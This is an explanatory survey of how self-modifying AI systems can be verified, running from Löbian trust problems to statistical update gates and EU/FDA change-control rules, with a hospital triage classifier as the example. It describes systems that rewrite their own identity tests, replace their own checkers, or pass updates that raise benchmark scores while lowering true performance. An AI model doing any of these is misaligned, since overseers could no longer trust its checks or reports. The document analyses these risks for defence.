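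*Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (Hibbard, 2014) proposes avoiding infinite sets because, according to current physics, the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information. It proposes a logic for such a universe that is both consistent and complete. Exhaustive checking could in principle answer every question in a finite world, but an agent inside that world would not have the resources to do it.

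### How trust runs out

The simplest way around the obstacle is for each agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. T₀ is ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, and T₂ is T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁.

| Generation | Theory it uses | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | One that uses T₁ |
| Second | T₁ | One that uses T₀ |
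| Third | T₀ | None that uses T₀ |

The third generation could still approve a successor that used an even weaker theory, but that only postpones the problem. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times. They find this unsatisfactory because a system meant to improve has to give up some reasoning power with each rewrite.

For a series of known length, the loss of proving power may be quite small. An agent that started with T₅₂₀ could approve ten years of weekly successors. Later generations would lose some theorems, such as the consistency of T₅₁₉, but would probably rarely need them. But the designers would have to choose the number of generations in advance and believe that the strongest theory in the series is sound.

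### Series of agents that never end

Fallenstein found an endless sequence of theories in which the numbers go up instead of down. Each theory Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is right, but only about claims that something holds at every point, where a computer can check each point separately. An example is "at every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by then". The severity rule for the triage classifier also has this form, since it is a claim about every patient. According to *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the "consistency waterfall" construction has a similar limitation. Another construction, called parametric polymorphism, requires the designers to divide the agent's goal into separate time steps.

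Weaver instead adds a symbol □ to the theory, where □A means that A is *assertible*, that is, that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The axioms allow a step from A to □A, but not from □A back to A. The theory can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible, because an extra axiom makes the ordinary axioms assertible and every inference from assertible statements gives another assertible statement. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the theory proves only that its theorems are assertible, not that they are true.

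Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that whenever a proof of A would permit an action, a proof of □A also permits it. The machine can now act on its assistant's report without checking the proof.

But people outside the system still have to know that the original theory is sound. Weaver proves that if it is, the extended theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone is not enough, since one can add the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to arithmetic without producing a contradiction. The extended version of that theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and therefore that everything is, so an agent using it would have permission to do anything.

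It is harder to approve a successor that will act on its own. One of Weaver's suggestions is to forbid the successor from acting, so that it only proves theorems for the original agent. The other gives each agent in an endless series a number, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on. An agent may act if it can prove that its action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible κ times over (□□…□, with κ boxes). The numbers satisfy

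κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1, …

so each agent's rule is slightly stricter than its predecessor's, and each agent can approve the next. Any finite number of these equations has a solution. For a hundred agents, κ₁ could be 1,000. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so the equations never produce a contradiction. Yet no ordinary whole number can be κ₁, because it would have to go down by one forever without reaching zero. Weaver sees the same "nonstandard flavor" in two endless series from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, and thinks that it is probably unavoidable unless somebody restates the problem.

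The obstacle also affects ordinary models of knowledge and belief. These models commonly assume that an agent believes every logical theorem, believes what follows from its beliefs, and believes that it has the beliefs it has. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these three assumptions are enough to derive Löb's theorem for an agent that can form sentences about its own beliefs. Adding the assumption that the agent never believes a contradiction makes the logic itself inconsistent. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this.

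### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Paul Christiano and colleagues tried replacing proof with probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post from 2013 about their result, gives this principle for an agent whose probability for φ is P(φ):

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

In words, if the agent's probability lies strictly between two values, the agent is certain that it does.

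The sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%" is true if the agent gives it 29% and false if the agent gives it 30%. Christiano's agent gives it almost exactly 30%. The agent is certain that its probability is between 29.99% and 30.001%, but unsure whether it is below 30%. It avoids the contradiction by giving up exact knowledge of its own probabilities, which is a small loss.

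Two other gaps are more serious. The proof shows that a suitable set of probabilities exists but not how to compute it. According to the post, nobody had yet shown how a self-modifying agent could use the method to trust a successor.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its successors too easily can put off a task forever. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, the agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so waiting does no harm. The agent makes the same argument at every step and never presses the button.

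This argument works only if the agent trusts its own future proofs. An agent that uses ZFC can't prove that waiting is safe, so it takes its default action and presses the button. The same Löbian obstacle that prevents agents from approving harmless successors therefore also prevents this mistake. A good way around the obstacle must not bring the mistake back.

Using probabilities instead of proof does not remove the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that Christiano and colleagues' system is subject to it in almost the same form as proof-based systems. Enough confidence in the successor is sufficient to cause the problem, because an agent that is practically certain its future self will press the button has little reason to press it now.

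A deadline prevents the mistake. If somebody must press the button by noon, the agent can't put it off at the last step before noon. A self-modifying triage system with a duty to arrange a full reassessment "eventually" could pass that duty from version to version forever, so the duty needs a deadline.

Fallenstein and Soares also consider an agent that values later rewards less. If the most it can earn halves at each step, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on, all the rewards after the eleventh step add up to at most about 0.001. The agent can then express a claim about its infinite future as a claim about every finite stretch of that future, a kind of claim that Fallenstein's rising sequence can handle.

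### Tiling without proofs

Later research mostly concerns agents that maximise expected utility. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with them is not motivated to change them. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents use updateless decision theory, so each chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in.

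One version of this theory chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. It is easy to prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself, but this says little about trust, because the agent never relies on a later decision. Demski and colleagues want a result in which the agent doesn't know what its successor will do and trusts it because of how it decides. They prove one for an agent that chooses one action at a time, using five assumptions:

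- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation.
- Self-modification has no effect on the outcome apart from the change in behaviour.
- The agent knows the rule by which its later self will decide.
- The best later action, considered alone, is also the best when the agent plans both actions together.
- The agent's estimate of how well its later self will do is at least as high as if it knew which action its later self would choose.

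Demski and colleagues consider the last of these too strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The conclusion is also modest, because the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself but may be indifferent. Tiling preserves whatever properties the agent started with, good or bad, so somebody still has to show that the baseline is safe.

A more realistic theorem would need to cover agents that haven't had time to work out everything that follows from what they know. *Logical induction*, a method from Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and no easily computed betting strategy can exploit those probabilities indefinitely. It also handles some reasoning about its own probabilities. According to Demski and colleagues, it doesn't yet support a suitable form of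 updateless decision theory, because an updateless agent would rely on its earliest beliefs, and in logical induction these can be almost anything. Demski's team suggests extra conditions that it conjectures would lead to a theorem.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of working notes, relaxes the chess-move assumption. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, no self-modification looks better than the best alternative by more than ε. For this apparent advantage to disappear, the error for every possible self-modification must shrink to zero as the agent learns. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

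### Systems that rewrite their own identity tests

All of these approaches assume in advance what must survive an update, whether a goal, a rule for acting or a way of deciding. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) asks what happens if a system can also change the tests for whether its successors count as the same system.

Suppose a future triage system contains its own identity test, under which a successor counts as the same system if it misses at most 2% of urgent patients. Version 8 changes the limit to 5%, and version 9 misses 4%. Version 9 is then the same system by version 8's test but not by the baseline's.

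Perrier describes such cases with three operators, which are mathematical rules for transforming a state. U updates the system, D labels its parts so that one can tell them apart, and R builds the system's description of itself from those labels. An identity test is a fourth operator, Π, which picks out the features that must survive. The test survives the update if it doesn't matter which of the two comes first:

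UΠ = ΠU.

In *weak* self-modification, some test survives the update and is also compatible with the labels and the self-description. In *strong* self-modification, the update interferes with the labels. Perrier concludes that a strongly self-modifying system has an identity only relative to a chosen frame. Its self-descriptions also become unreliable, because describing itself and then updating that description usually gives a different result from updating first and then describing itself.

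The mathematics doesn't fully support this conclusion. Perrier proves that a surviving test must also be compatible with UD − DU, the difference between labelling before and after the update. That rules out some tests but not necessarily all of them. Take a system with four parts and an update that swaps part 1 with part 2 and part 3 with part 4. Every label now belongs to a different part, so the update meets Perrier's conditions for strong self-modification. But parts 1 and 2 together still form the same group, and a test that looks only at that group survives. (This assumes that the self-description is simply the list of labels.)

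If a system may make any change, then for every test there is some update that would make the system fail it. Which tests the system can keep passing therefore depends on which updates the designers permit, and the hospital's proof obligation already includes a list of permitted updates.

An identity claim about such a system is still meaningful if it names the test and the version that the test comes from. "Version 9 is the same as the baseline by the baseline's test" is false, and version 8 can't make it true by changing its own copy of the test. To check the claim, though, somebody must have kept the baseline's test where the system couldn't alter it. Perrier notes that source control, deployment procedures and institutional records do this for ordinary software. If the system can rewrite the test, its own statement that it is still the same should not be treated as evidence. The safety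 question doesn't depend on identity, since people can check version 9 against a specification they stored elsewhere.

### Whether this matters for learned systems

Self-improving AI systems today do not search for proofs that their rewrites are useful. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) notes that practical systems based on language models use empirical tests because the proofs are intractable. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of modified coding agents and selects among them by benchmark score. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), its underlying language models stay frozen. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof for each update with statistical evidence. None of these systems has to prove that its successor's future proofs will be true,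 so none faces the Löbian obstacle. Perrier also accepts that the Darwin Gödel Machine leaves part of itself fixed and so falls short of the most extreme form of self-modification.

Fallenstein and Soares gave two reasons for studying the obstacle anyway. They expected a self-improving system to use formal logic whenever it needed very high confidence in a property of its successor's code. That was speculative in 2014, but AI systems have since become very good at finding formal proofs. They also expected similar problems in systems that don't use proofs, as with the procrastination paradox.

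*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example that applies to any automatic gate, including a test suite or another AI model. As with the halting problem, a proposed update can run a copy of the gate on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verdict implies, so the gate is wrong whether it approves or rejects the update. Making the gate random doesn't help. If a random gate always finished and erred at most a third of the time, one could simulate every possible sequence of its coin tosses and choose the more likely verdict. That would produce a gate that never errs, which is impossible.

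A cautious gate can reject every update of this kind, and the only loss is some improvements. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can reliably find improvements if it runs a limited test on a limited list of candidates. But these improvements are in the test score, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. For example, if the test covers 100 tasks, each update could fix one of them and break two tasks outside the test. Systems that select their successors by benchmark scores face this problem now, whereas the Löbian obstacle would affect them only if they began to rely on their successors' proofs.

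Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system's safety can be certified permanently only if its behaviour has stopped evolving. That is too strong for a particular safety property, because a network that stays inside a certified box of weights can keep changing its behaviour while the certificate remains valid. Gumbau Mezquita argues more convincingly that every method of containment restricts the permitted updates, takes time for checking or makes the guarantee less exact.

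Designers can avoid the Löbian obstacle by keeping a fixed checker outside the system, but then the system cannot improve that checker. A company might let a system replace its own checker, perhaps because updates come too fast for people to review. The obstacle would then apply to any blanket proof that the next checker is trustworthy. Without such a proof, a small risk at each replacement would add up over many replacements. Nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory solution for this case.

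## Accepting updates on statistical evidence

The triage provider can prove that a higher severity score never lowers a patient's priority, but it can't prove that this week's classifier misses fewer emergencies than last week's. The hospital needs data to judge that, and a rule for using the data that still works after hundreds of updates. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed such a rule, the *Statistical Gödel Machine*, in *SGM* and revised it heavily in September 2026. Like the original Gödel machine, the system changes only when it has justified the change, but it uses a statistical test instead of a proof.

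### The procedure

The gate handles each candidate update in five steps:

1. Freeze the candidate. From here until the decision, nobody may alter it or the version in use.
2. Reserve part of the error budget. The test of candidate number k gets a share αₖ, which is the highest chance of a wrong acceptance that this test may have.
3. Draw fresh paired evidence by running both versions on the same newly drawn cases. For each urgent patient, let X be 1 if only the candidate catches the patient, −1 if only the current version does, and 0 if both do equally well.
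4. Accept the candidate only if the test rejects the null hypothesis that the true average of X is zero or less.
5. Record the outcome. If the test fails, the current version stays, and the share αₖ is spent all the same.

A provider can screen many candidates on other data and run this test only on the promising ones. Screening uses none of the budget, because no candidate can enter service through screening alone.

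The order of the steps matters. If the provider saw the fresh records before freezing the candidate, it could fit the candidate to them. If the hospital could choose αₖ after seeing the result, it could always pick a value that lets the candidate pass.

### Why the total risk stays within the budget

Let δ be the total error budget, say 5%. Suppose that a candidate that is no improvement passes test k with probability at most αₖ, whatever happened in earlier attempts, and that α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … is at most δ. Then the chance that the gate ever accepts a non-improving update is at most δ.

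The proof takes two lines. Let Bₖ be the event that the gate accepts a non-improving candidate at attempt k, so that P(Bₖ) ≤ αₖ. As before, the chance of at least one such event is at most the sum of their chances:

P(B₁ or B₂ or B₃ or …) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

The attempts don't have to be independent. The provider may design its eighth candidate based on everything that happened to the first seven, as long as the eighth test still errs with probability at most α₈ given that history. Testing each candidate on fresh evidence makes this condition believable.

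Wu and colleagues' main schedule is

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, and the first K shares add up to δ × (1 − 1/(K + 1)). This total is always below δ, so nobody has to say in advance how many updates there will be. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42% and the tenth 0.045%. A hospital that knows it will run 520 tests could instead give each an equal share of about 0.0096%, which is smaller for the first 22 tests but larger from the 23rd onwards.

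With probability at least 95%, then, every accepted version is better than the one it replaced, and therefore better than all earlier versions. Requiring each version to be only "close enough" to the last would not guarantee this, because small losses could add up. In that case, if the baseline misses at most 2% of urgent patients, so does every accepted version after it. Both conclusions assume that the measure and the mix of patients stay the same and that the hospital installs exactly what it tested.

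### Looking at the evidence more than once

Hospital staff will want to check the results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. With an ordinary test, this breaks the guarantee. Suppose the staff count only the patients whom exactly one version catches, scoring each as a win for that version. They accept the update if it wins all of the first 5, at least 7 of the first 8, or at least 9 of the first 11. If the two versions are equally good, each is equally likely to win each time. Each test alone would then wrongly accept a useless update less than 4% of the time, but together they would do so 6.3% of the time. Staff who kept adding such tests would eventually accept almost any useless update.

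A test based on betting avoids this. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) gives a simple version. The tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets half of the current wealth on the candidate each time the versions disagree, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the candidate is no better, the wealth does not grow on average. The tester accepts the candidate if the wealth ever reaches 1/α. When α is 5%, that threshold is 20, and eight wins in a row from the start would be enough to pass it.

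The test errs at most 5% of the time because the average wealth across useless candidates is at most 1, even if the tester stops on reaching 20. Wealth is never negative, so if more than one useless candidate in 20 reached 20, the average would be above 1. This argument doesn't depend on when the tester looks or stops. It is a case of Ville's inequality. The wealth is a martingale if the two versions are equally good, so the test is one concrete use of Steinhardt's suggestion.

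In ZayxShawn's experiments, a separate language model repeatedly proposed changes to the instructions of a small one. When no real improvement was available, the usual rule, which keeps any change that raises the score, accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and a later audit found no benefit in 72–100% of them. The betting test accepted almost none. But it allows a 5% risk for each candidate, so 520 useless candidates could lead to as many as 26 wrong acceptances on average. Combining the bet with Wu and colleagues' schedule fixes this by raising the required wealth from 40 at the first attempt to 2,200 at the tenth. Reaching those levels takes 10 wins in a row at the first attempt and 19 at the tenth.

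Each candidate must also start from a wealth of 1. In the 2025 version of the Statistical Gödel Machine, the wealth carried over from one candidate to the next, so after a good update had pushed the wealth past 20, a useless one could have passed at once.

### What the evidence costs

Suppose the hospital fixes the number of patients in advance and uses Hoeffding's inequality. X lies between −1 and 1, so the candidate passes if its average over n patients is above √(2 ln(1/αₖ)/n). For a true gain g to pass with probability 1 − β, the hospital needs about

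n = 2 × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))² / g².

With a total budget of 5%, the first attempt needs about 236,000 pairs to have a 90% chance of detecting a gain of one percentage point, such as a fall in the miss rate from 2% to 1%. The tenth needs about 368,000. At 20 urgent patients a day, the first attempt would take 32 years.

The shrinking shares increase n only slowly, because n depends on their logarithm. By attempt 520 the share is about 135,000 times smaller than at the start, yet n is only two and a half times larger, at about 595,000. The sample size n is large mainly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the possibility that the two versions disagree about every patient, though two triage classifiers seldom disagree. Suppose the candidate newly catches 1.5% of urgent patients and newly misses 0.5%. An exact test that counts wins and losses, which Wu and colleagues use in their largest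 experiment, then needs only about 2,000 patients at the first attempt and 4,000 at the tenth.

One hospital takes 100 days to see even 2,000 patients, and the provider sends a new version every week. If all twelve licensed institutions were equally busy and pooled their patients, they would have 1,680 a week, nearly enough for one attempt. But the result would only describe their average performance, and the new version could still be worse at one hospital.

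### Fresh records and old ones

Reusing the same records instead would let later candidates gradually fit them. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) discusses one remedy, telling the provider only whether each candidate passed. There are then two possible second candidates, one for each answer, four possible third candidates, and at most 1,023 possible candidates in total over ten attempts.

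The hospital could therefore run every test at a level of 5%/1,023, and the chance of any wrong acceptance would stay below 5%. By the Hoeffding formula, about 436,000 records would be enough for all ten attempts, whereas ten fresh samples would take 3.2 million. This works only if the provider has no other way to learn about the records and if the records still resemble those of the patients now arriving, which becomes less plausible as the records age.

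Wu and colleagues instead reuse a fixed pool of data, drawing a new random sample from it for each test. Each test is valid, but only for claims about the pool. Candidates can still adapt to the pool, so their improvement on it may not carry over to anyone outside it.

### What the gate did in experiments

The main controlled experiment used a program that estimates integrals and has to choose how finely to divide the range. Wu and colleagues knew the true success rate of every setting, so they could tell good updates from bad ones. They simulated 2,000 series of updates under each acceptance policy. When updates only had to pass a short screening test, 76.5% of the series accepted at least one bad update. With the full gate, none did, which puts the true rate below about 0.2%. The average final success rate was 77.7% with the full gate, compared with 75.8% with the screening test alone,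 but the gate used about 8.9 times as many evaluations.

That comparison overstates the benefit of the error budget, because most of the improvement came from adding a second test. A policy that gave every confirmation test the full 5%, with no shared budget, also made no errors, and it had a very slightly higher success rate and needed fewer evaluations. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate integrals, even screening alone made no errors, so the gate only added computation.

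In a second simulation, each series had 40 rounds and mixed helpful, useless and harmful candidates. The budget did reduce errors, but some useful improvements were lost as a result.

| Size of the larger gains on offer | Policy | Series with a wrong acceptance | Useful updates accepted per series | Pairs used per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% for every test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | Shared 5% budget | 0.15% | 5.03 | 7,135 |
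| 0.10 | 5% for every test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | Shared 5% budget | 0.15% | 0.32 | 6,737 |

With the smaller gains, the shared budget lost three quarters of the useful updates. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of updates that made no difference. Even the policy without a budget accepted at most one harmful update in 2,000 series.

A better test would recover only some of these losses. For a gain of 0.10 at the tenth attempt, the gate's test had a 4.6% chance of accepting, compared with 28.7% with the full 5%. One reason is that the test bet a fifth of its wealth on every case. That is slightly too much for so small an advantage, so its wealth tended to shrink even when the candidate was better. But Wu and colleagues calculate that no test with the same share of the 5% and at most 512 cases could have more than a 14.6% chance of accepting. To accept more of the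 small gains, the hospital would need more data or a larger budget.

They also tried the gate on a real neural network, an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each round they continued the training at three different learning rates (how far the weights move at each step) and submitted the best result to the gate. The first candidate won on 3,941 of 25,000 draws and lost on 954, a gain of 11.9 points, and the gate accepted it. The next candidate, trained from the accepted version, had scored 0.4 points higher in development, but it won 401 draws and lost 405, and the gate rejected it.

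On separate photographs, the accepted update raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the refused update scored 0.04 points higher still. The gate may therefore have rejected a tiny improvement, though a difference that small could easily be chance. The procedure worked from end to end, but this wasn't a hard test, because the guarantee concerned a pool of 49,968 photographs, and running both versions on all of them would have taken about a minute and given the exact answer.

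The 2025 version reported more successes, including a gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small images. In the 2026 version, Wu and colleagues write that this figure came from a different baseline and that comparing matched pairs gives a gain of 1.5 points. They no longer count the CIFAR-100 result or two other reported acceptances as certified improvements.

### Gradual decline and a budget that runs out

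In Feng and colleagues' 2019 simulation of bio-creep, sensitivity and specificity fell from about 79% to 72% over 200 rounds under the rule that compared each update only with its predecessor, even though each test was valid at the 5% level. Under the two policies that compared each candidate with every version approved so far, they ended at about 78%.

Those two policies also limit errors over time. One limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. In the simulations, the window was 15 rounds and the limit was 0.2. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. This lets approvals continue, but it doesn't bound the lifetime risk. Over 520 weekly updates, the same limit would permit about seven bad approvals. The other policy restores allowance whenever a new version proves superior to the last benchmark, so a developer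 that makes real progress gets more chances to update.

If the window never ends, the policy uses up its error allowance and can't regain it, a problem statisticians call "alpha-death". Feng and colleagues concluded that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updating. They suggested a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

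Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for their own gate. If every attempt uses at most N cases, each a win or a loss, a real improvement is at most C times as likely to pass as a useless update, where C depends only on N. Its chance of passing at attempt k is at most Cαₖ, so the expected number of acceptances over all time is at most C(α₁ + α₂ + …) ≤ Cδ. This bound is finite even if every candidate is a real improvement, so acceptances must eventually stop. But for N = 512, C can be as large as 2⁵¹², so the theorem does not show when they will stop.

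Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, reaches a similar result for shares that shrink like 1/kᵖ with p above 1, and notes that the result may not hold for shares that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(k ln² k). Under Wu and colleagues' condition, slower shrinking doesn't help, but larger samples can, and by the Hoeffding formula sample sizes need to grow only slowly. Scrivens also points out that proving an update safe adds no statistical risk, so a gate that relies on proofs can keep accepting updates for as long as it can find them.

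Feng and colleagues assumed a constant population, but they also simulated a case in which the ranking of the models keeps changing. Bad updates then looked good in particular periods, and the gated system ended with a sensitivity of about 63%, compared with 77% for the original model left unchanged. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) states that such procedures control the error rate only if the data come independently from one distribution over the entire period. An outbreak violates that assumption at the time when the hospital most wants to update.

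### Two successors from 2026

Both newer proposals concern agents built on language models. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent rewrites its *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and code around the model.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a system that builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine. Its gate uses one of the slowly shrinking schedules, which leaves more of the budget for late attempts. It also subtracts a correction for how an update changes the agent's future data. Sengupta states that nobody has proved the combination safe. Unlike the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate, SEA's accepts an update if the lower confidence bound on the gain is above a small negative number. This tolerates small losses, which can add up as they do in bio-creep.

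The gate hardly affected the results. When Sengupta tested it alone on 52 real software bugs, it accepted no edits. The main runs left it out because one round took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for all the other components together. With no edits accepted, the agent in the gate-only test was in effect the same as the control, yet it fixed 36 bugs and the control fixed 29. Luck alone can therefore produce a difference of seven bugs, which is more than the full system's reported gain of five over the control.

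Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, which they first called *Safe Harness*, start from the worry that an agent may fix its failures and break what used to work. Let Z be the share of tasks that the agent now fails, L the improvement on those tasks (averaged over all tasks), and D the average size of the change on the tasks it now solves. Then

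overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

The basic rule sets a limit on D and assumes that all the permitted change is loss. If the agent solves 80% of tasks and the limit is 5%, the update could lose 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, so it must gain more than 4 points on the tasks the agent currently fails, plus a margin for sampling error. An agent that solves 96% of tasks can gain at most 4 points, but the possible loss is 4.8 points, so the rule would reject even a perfect update. A second rule subtracts only the losses that testers measure for the particular candidate, with a margin for error, and can still approve updates to such an agent.

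Small gains take more test data to confirm than large ones, whatever rule is used. A classifier that misses 2% of urgent patients can improve by a full percentage point at most twice, so any longer series of improvements must include smaller gains. Under the Hoeffding formula, a gain one tenth the size needs a hundred times as many pairs. Cai and colleagues prove that, for any rule that rarely approves a change for the worse, the number of test runs needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the distance from a perfect score.

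In their experiment, an agent produced 288 candidate changes to the way it solves Python data-science problems. Each group of candidates was tested on 48 tasks, and only two candidates passed. On separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of the candidates appeared to meet the target, though these estimates are very uncertain. Further runs confirmed that at least one rejected candidate improved performance by 5.6 points or more on the tasks in those runs. Its estimated gain on the original tasks had been large enough, but 48 tasks were too few to be sure of it.

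### What the guarantee covers

The theorem concerns the average of X, so the gate, like the equivalence test, can pass an update that newly misses everyone with a rare condition. If the condition affects one urgent patient in 500 and the candidate newly catches one urgent patient in 100, the average gain is still 0.8 percentage points. Passing the update would not be an error, because the claim the gate tested is true. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not limit catastrophic losses of this kind. A separate test for a known condition would need its own share of the budget.

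The guarantee also depends on a fixed objective. If version 5 beats version 4 on missed emergencies and version 6 beats version 5 on false alarms, version 6 may miss more emergencies than version 4 did. And the gate can't correct for anything the measure leaves out, as in the series of updates that Moser and colleagues construct.

Passing the gate also does not make the new version the same system as the old one. The gate tests for improvement, so it should refuse an exact copy of the current version and accept a completely different model with a lower miss rate. The hospital therefore has to apply its identity criterion separately.

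The hospital's certificate requires a miss rate of at most 2%, so the hospital can keep the five steps and the schedule but test each candidate directly against that limit instead of against last week's version. The proof is the same, with "misses more than 2%" in place of "is no improvement". For a 90% chance of passing, a version with a true miss rate of 1% would need roughly 1,600 urgent patients at the first attempt and 3,500 at the tenth, about as many as the paired test needs. But an update that is only as good as its predecessor can now pass, and small losses cannot add up beyond the limit, because the limit doesn't move. The checker, the records and the running total of budget used belong in the protected verification layer, since a provider that could reset the total could give itself a new 5% budget whenever it wanted.

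## Approving, reassessing and recording updates

A new triage classifier can pass every test in the hospital's gate and still need a new certificate, because the law has its own rules about changes. In the European Union, these rules are in the AI Act of 2024, whose strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, including those for emergency patient triage. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

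### When a change counts as a substantial modification

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) of the Act defines this as a change, made after the system goes on sale or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the requirements or alter the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

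If the triage provider planned from the start to retrain every week and documented limits on the retraining, a retrained version within those limits is not a substantial modification. Without such a plan, retraining that made the classifier less accurate for patients over 70 could well be a substantial modification. Using the classifier to decide which patients to send home could well be one too, however accurate it was, because that is a different purpose.

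Recital 128, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, covers any change that "may affect" compliance, as Ferrario notes, whereas the definition in Article 3(23) covers only changes that do affect it. The difference matters when test results are inconclusive. In the earlier test on 500 patients, two versions had identical scores, but the data could not rule out a rise of 0.81 percentage points in the miss rate. The update might therefore have affected compliance, though nobody had shown that it did. A recital can't override an article, but a cautious hospital would collect more data before treating such an update as harmless.

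The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who carries out the assessment. For most high-risk systems on the Act's own list of uses, the provider assesses itself, with no outside body involved. For AI in products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the law on those products, and independent bodies may take part. (The Commission's online text does not yet include amendments made in 2026, so a provider should check the current version.)

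A new assessment can reuse some earlier test results. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. A proof can help identify those aspects. For example, the added rule for patients with very low oxygen can't cause new misses, so the old tests for misses still count.

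Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider. In Ferrario's case, the hospital's own data engineers changed the triage system without the original provider's oversight. If their changes were substantial, the hospital would be responsible for the new assessment.

### Changes planned in advance

Providers can avoid many reassessments by planning ahead. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. Schnurr observes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broad to make that assessment.

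A plan that said only "We will retrain the model when necessary" would be too broad to be useful, because it would cover almost any update and give assessors nothing to check. A better plan names the parts that may change and the tests that each version must pass. Ferrario thinks it is practically impossible to anticipate every acceptable change, especially for generative AI, so some good updates will still need a new assessment.

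In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed version of this approach, called a *predetermined change control plan*. Ferrario and Hatherley describe its original form, in which developers specify what kinds of change to expect and how they will make them safely, and then monitor performance in real use. The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 divides the plan into three parts:

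- a description of the modifications, including whether they happen automatically and whether every site gets the same version
- a modification protocol, which covers data, retraining, tests with acceptance criteria, and the way updates reach users
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Afterwards, the developer can release a covered change without a new submission, but only if the developer follows the protocol and the new version meets the criteria. The developer's test results replace a new review, but the FDA has already examined the test method. A change outside the plan may need a new submission. For the triage classifier, the plan could permit new weights and a new threshold, while adding chest X-rays as an input would fall outside it.

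Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance requires a mathematical proof. Providers may offer one, but the usual evidence is test results and documents. The two documents also set no confidence level or error budget for a whole series of updates. A developer could therefore propose a plan that allows each test a 5% chance of passing an unsafe version, and reviewers would have to notice how that risk accumulates over the series.

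### Dates and missing guidance

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act, partly because technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A triage classifier that is also a medical device may belong to both groups, so its provider should prepare for the earlier date.

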